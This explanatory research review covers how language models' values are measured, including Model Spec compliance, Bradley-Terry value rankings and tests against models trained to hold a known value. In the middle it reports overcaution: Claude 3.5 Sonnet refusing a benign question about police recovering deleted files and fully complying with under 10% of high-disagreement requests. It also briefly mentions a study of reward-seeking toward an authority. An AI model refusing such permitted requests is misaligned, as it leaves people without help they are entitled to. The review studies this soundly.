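This design removes several common confounds. Every model gets the same scenarios, so the topic mix can't differ. The scenarios have versions that favour opposite values, so loaded wording doesn't always help the same side. The scale describes what an answer does, so two answers with different wording can get the same score.

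Other confounds remain, because models can react differently to a loaded request and one of the twelve models is also the scorer. The lists of distinctive values don't use the scale, so a label such as "emotional depth" could reflect a warm tone.

A general habit of refusing can also look like opposition to the values being tested. Tim, a researcher who reanalysed the data in an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a volunteer who asks how police recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined, and scored 0 for "experience sharing" and 2 for "legal justice", the two values in the scenario. Refusals could affect many of the model's scores, since it fully complied with less than 10% of the high-disagreement requests.

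### Disagreement and breaches of a written specification

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement predicts if answers comply with OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers from five OpenAI models. An answer failed if the majority verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

| Scenarios | At least one model fails | All five fail |
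|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

A more varied set of answers is more likely to include a bad one, so the increase in the middle column is expected. But variety should make it less likely that all five fail, and that share rose too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many of these scenarios expose contradictions or gaps in the document. For example, helping with a risky request can break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions.

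Difficulty could also explain part of the link between disagreement and breaches, since a sensitive request might cause both. The judges agreed only moderately, with each pair giving the same verdict on 68 to 77% of answers.

Whatever the reason, this result helps predict which requests will cause trouble. It doesn't show that a model with a high honesty score will be more honest than other models in a new situation.

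### Do value rankings carry over to new behaviour?

Tim tested that kind of prediction with 43,960 of the high-disagreement scenarios. Each one counted as a contest between two values, and a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors, gave every value a strength θ for each language model. The probability that value 1 beats value 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂ + b)))

where b allows for wording that favours one side. Grok 4 had a θ of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", so with neutral wording it should favour dramatic craft 99.9% of the time. The figures for GPT-4.1 mini were 1.71 and −0.02, which gives 85%.

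The rankings predicted the winners of contests left out of the calculation with 62.4% accuracy for o4-mini, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88.1% for Grok 4, where chance is 50%. But these contests came from the same collection and had the same scorer as the others, so a habit that misled the scorer would raise the accuracy.

Accurately predicting a model's choices from its value ranking also doesn't show that its values differ from those of other models. The collection includes labels such as "ethical negligence", which most models probably rank low, so one model's ranking might predict another's choices fairly well. A researcher could test this by predicting model A's choices from model B's ranking, then from A's own. Only the improvement in accuracy from using A's own ranking would be evidence that the two models differ.

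Tim then tested the rankings on longer conversations with four models and 20 pairs of values, using Petri, an auditing tool in which one model talks to another and a grader scores the result. Each model tended to favor the value with the higher θ, though GPT-4.1 mini did so less reliably. Differences between models were harder to predict, and the rankings worked for only some pairs of models. Tim had chosen value pairs with large predicted differences, which made the test easier. Some of the pairs were also close to matters of style. For example, a preference for dramatic craft over narrative restraint may be little more than a way of writing.

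In the last test, Tim rewrote borderline requests to mention a value that the model ranked highly, but this generally did not make the model less likely to refuse. For example, Grok 4 ranked "academic excellence" highly, so Tim added a remark about doing well in a calculus exam to a request for reasons why women are bad drivers. Answering that request wouldn't promote academic excellence even with the remark, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence against the ranking. Tim suggests that models may also have learned firm refusal rules that override other values.

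In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a clearer link between values and new behaviour. They ranked 16 values by how often each model chose actions that supported them in 3,000 dilemmas. They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more, and the models' answers correlated slightly negatively with the rankings from their choices (−0.12 and −0.32). Both models placed privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices.

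Across 28 models, the ratings based on choices predicted scores on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models resist harmful requests. Models that gave more priority to privacy, truthfulness or respect tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51). Those that gave more priority to care, learning or sustainability tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55).

Six of the 16 values had a significant link, while chance alone would produce about one. The tests aren't independent, though, because a model that rates one value higher has to rate others lower, and many of the models belong to the same families. General safety training may have made models both prioritise privacy more and resist harmful requests more. In that case the ratings would still reflect more than phrasing, but privacy would not be the cause of the safer behaviour.

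### Testing a method on models with a known difference

With ordinary models, nobody knows the true value difference in advance. A researcher can get around this by creating one. Suppose a model supports road charges in 60% of its answers. The researcher trains one copy to give more weight to clean air, which raises its support to 80%. A second copy gets only an instruction to write in short, formal sentences, and readers confirm that its support is still 60%. Two methods then estimate each version's support:

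| | Original | Trained to favour clean air | Told to change style |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Method 1 | 60% | 78% | 61% |
| Method 2 | 60% | 78% | 74% |

Both methods detect the change in values, but method 2 also shows a 14-point gap when only the writing style changes. If it later shows a similar gap between two other models, style alone could explain it. Unlike this test, which changes only how the model writes, UniVaR's negative control kept the same models and changed the questions.

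No published study seems to have run this full design. The closest is *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025), which trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B to give the lowest rating to statements about one of Schwartz's ten values. The training data kept the original ratings for the other nine. As a control, the study trained another copy on the same questions with all the original ratings, so that training itself could not explain a difference.

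On new survey statements, ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on a six-point scale, while ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6 points. So the survey could detect a known difference in how models answered surveys.

Nie and colleagues next gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. They measured how far each model's verdicts moved in the direction expected of someone who cares less about the value. Verdicts moved as expected in all three models for five of the seven values with enough posts, including security and benevolence. For power, they clearly did so only in Llama. For conformity, they did not move as expected in any of the models, although the survey ratings for conformity had fallen.

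The wording of the training statements was part of the reason. Most statements about conformity described restraint or following rules. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the average shift in verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models. Rewriting statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism in the opposite way weakened their effects. Two models could therefore differ clearly on a conformity survey and still judge real conflicts alike.

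The experiment included no copy of the model that differed only in style, so it can't show how often the survey would report a false difference. Adding one would be fairly easy, and researchers already use models with known behaviour to check other measures. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training each model to please one known authority, to test whether a method identifies that authority. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 five sets of instructions, one of which makes it decline every request, and checks whether a scoring guide ranks the results as expected.

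### What if values depend on the situation?

When a measure of values fails to predict what a model does, the fault may lie in the behavioural test rather than the measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that researchers often use behavioural tasks without independently checking that they reflect the intended trait.

Another possibility is that a model favours different things in different situations. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the mismatch between six models' stated values and their actions varied by value, culture and social topic. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, all ten models gave security more priority when a high-pressure prompt required an immediate, binding choice. In one model, three versions of that prompt produced similar shifts, with an average correlation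 of 0.84, so the effect did not depend on a single wording.

Some situations also leave little room for a model's values to affect what it does. For example, a model that usually recommends seeing the other person's side may not do so when that side is plainly harmful. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compared self-reports only with scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, but the self-reports still predicted the models' behavior poorly.

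People can also use this objection to defend a bad measure, by blaming the situation for any failed prediction. To avoid this, researchers have to say in advance which situations matter and then test new cases of each. Suppose A recommends the congestion charge in 80% of cases when it advises a resident and in 30% when it drafts policy for a city. The researchers then write new requests of both kinds, with different wording. If the rates are again near 80% and 30%, A's stance probably does depend on the situation. If both are now near 50%, the original pattern probably came from the particular requests or from chance.
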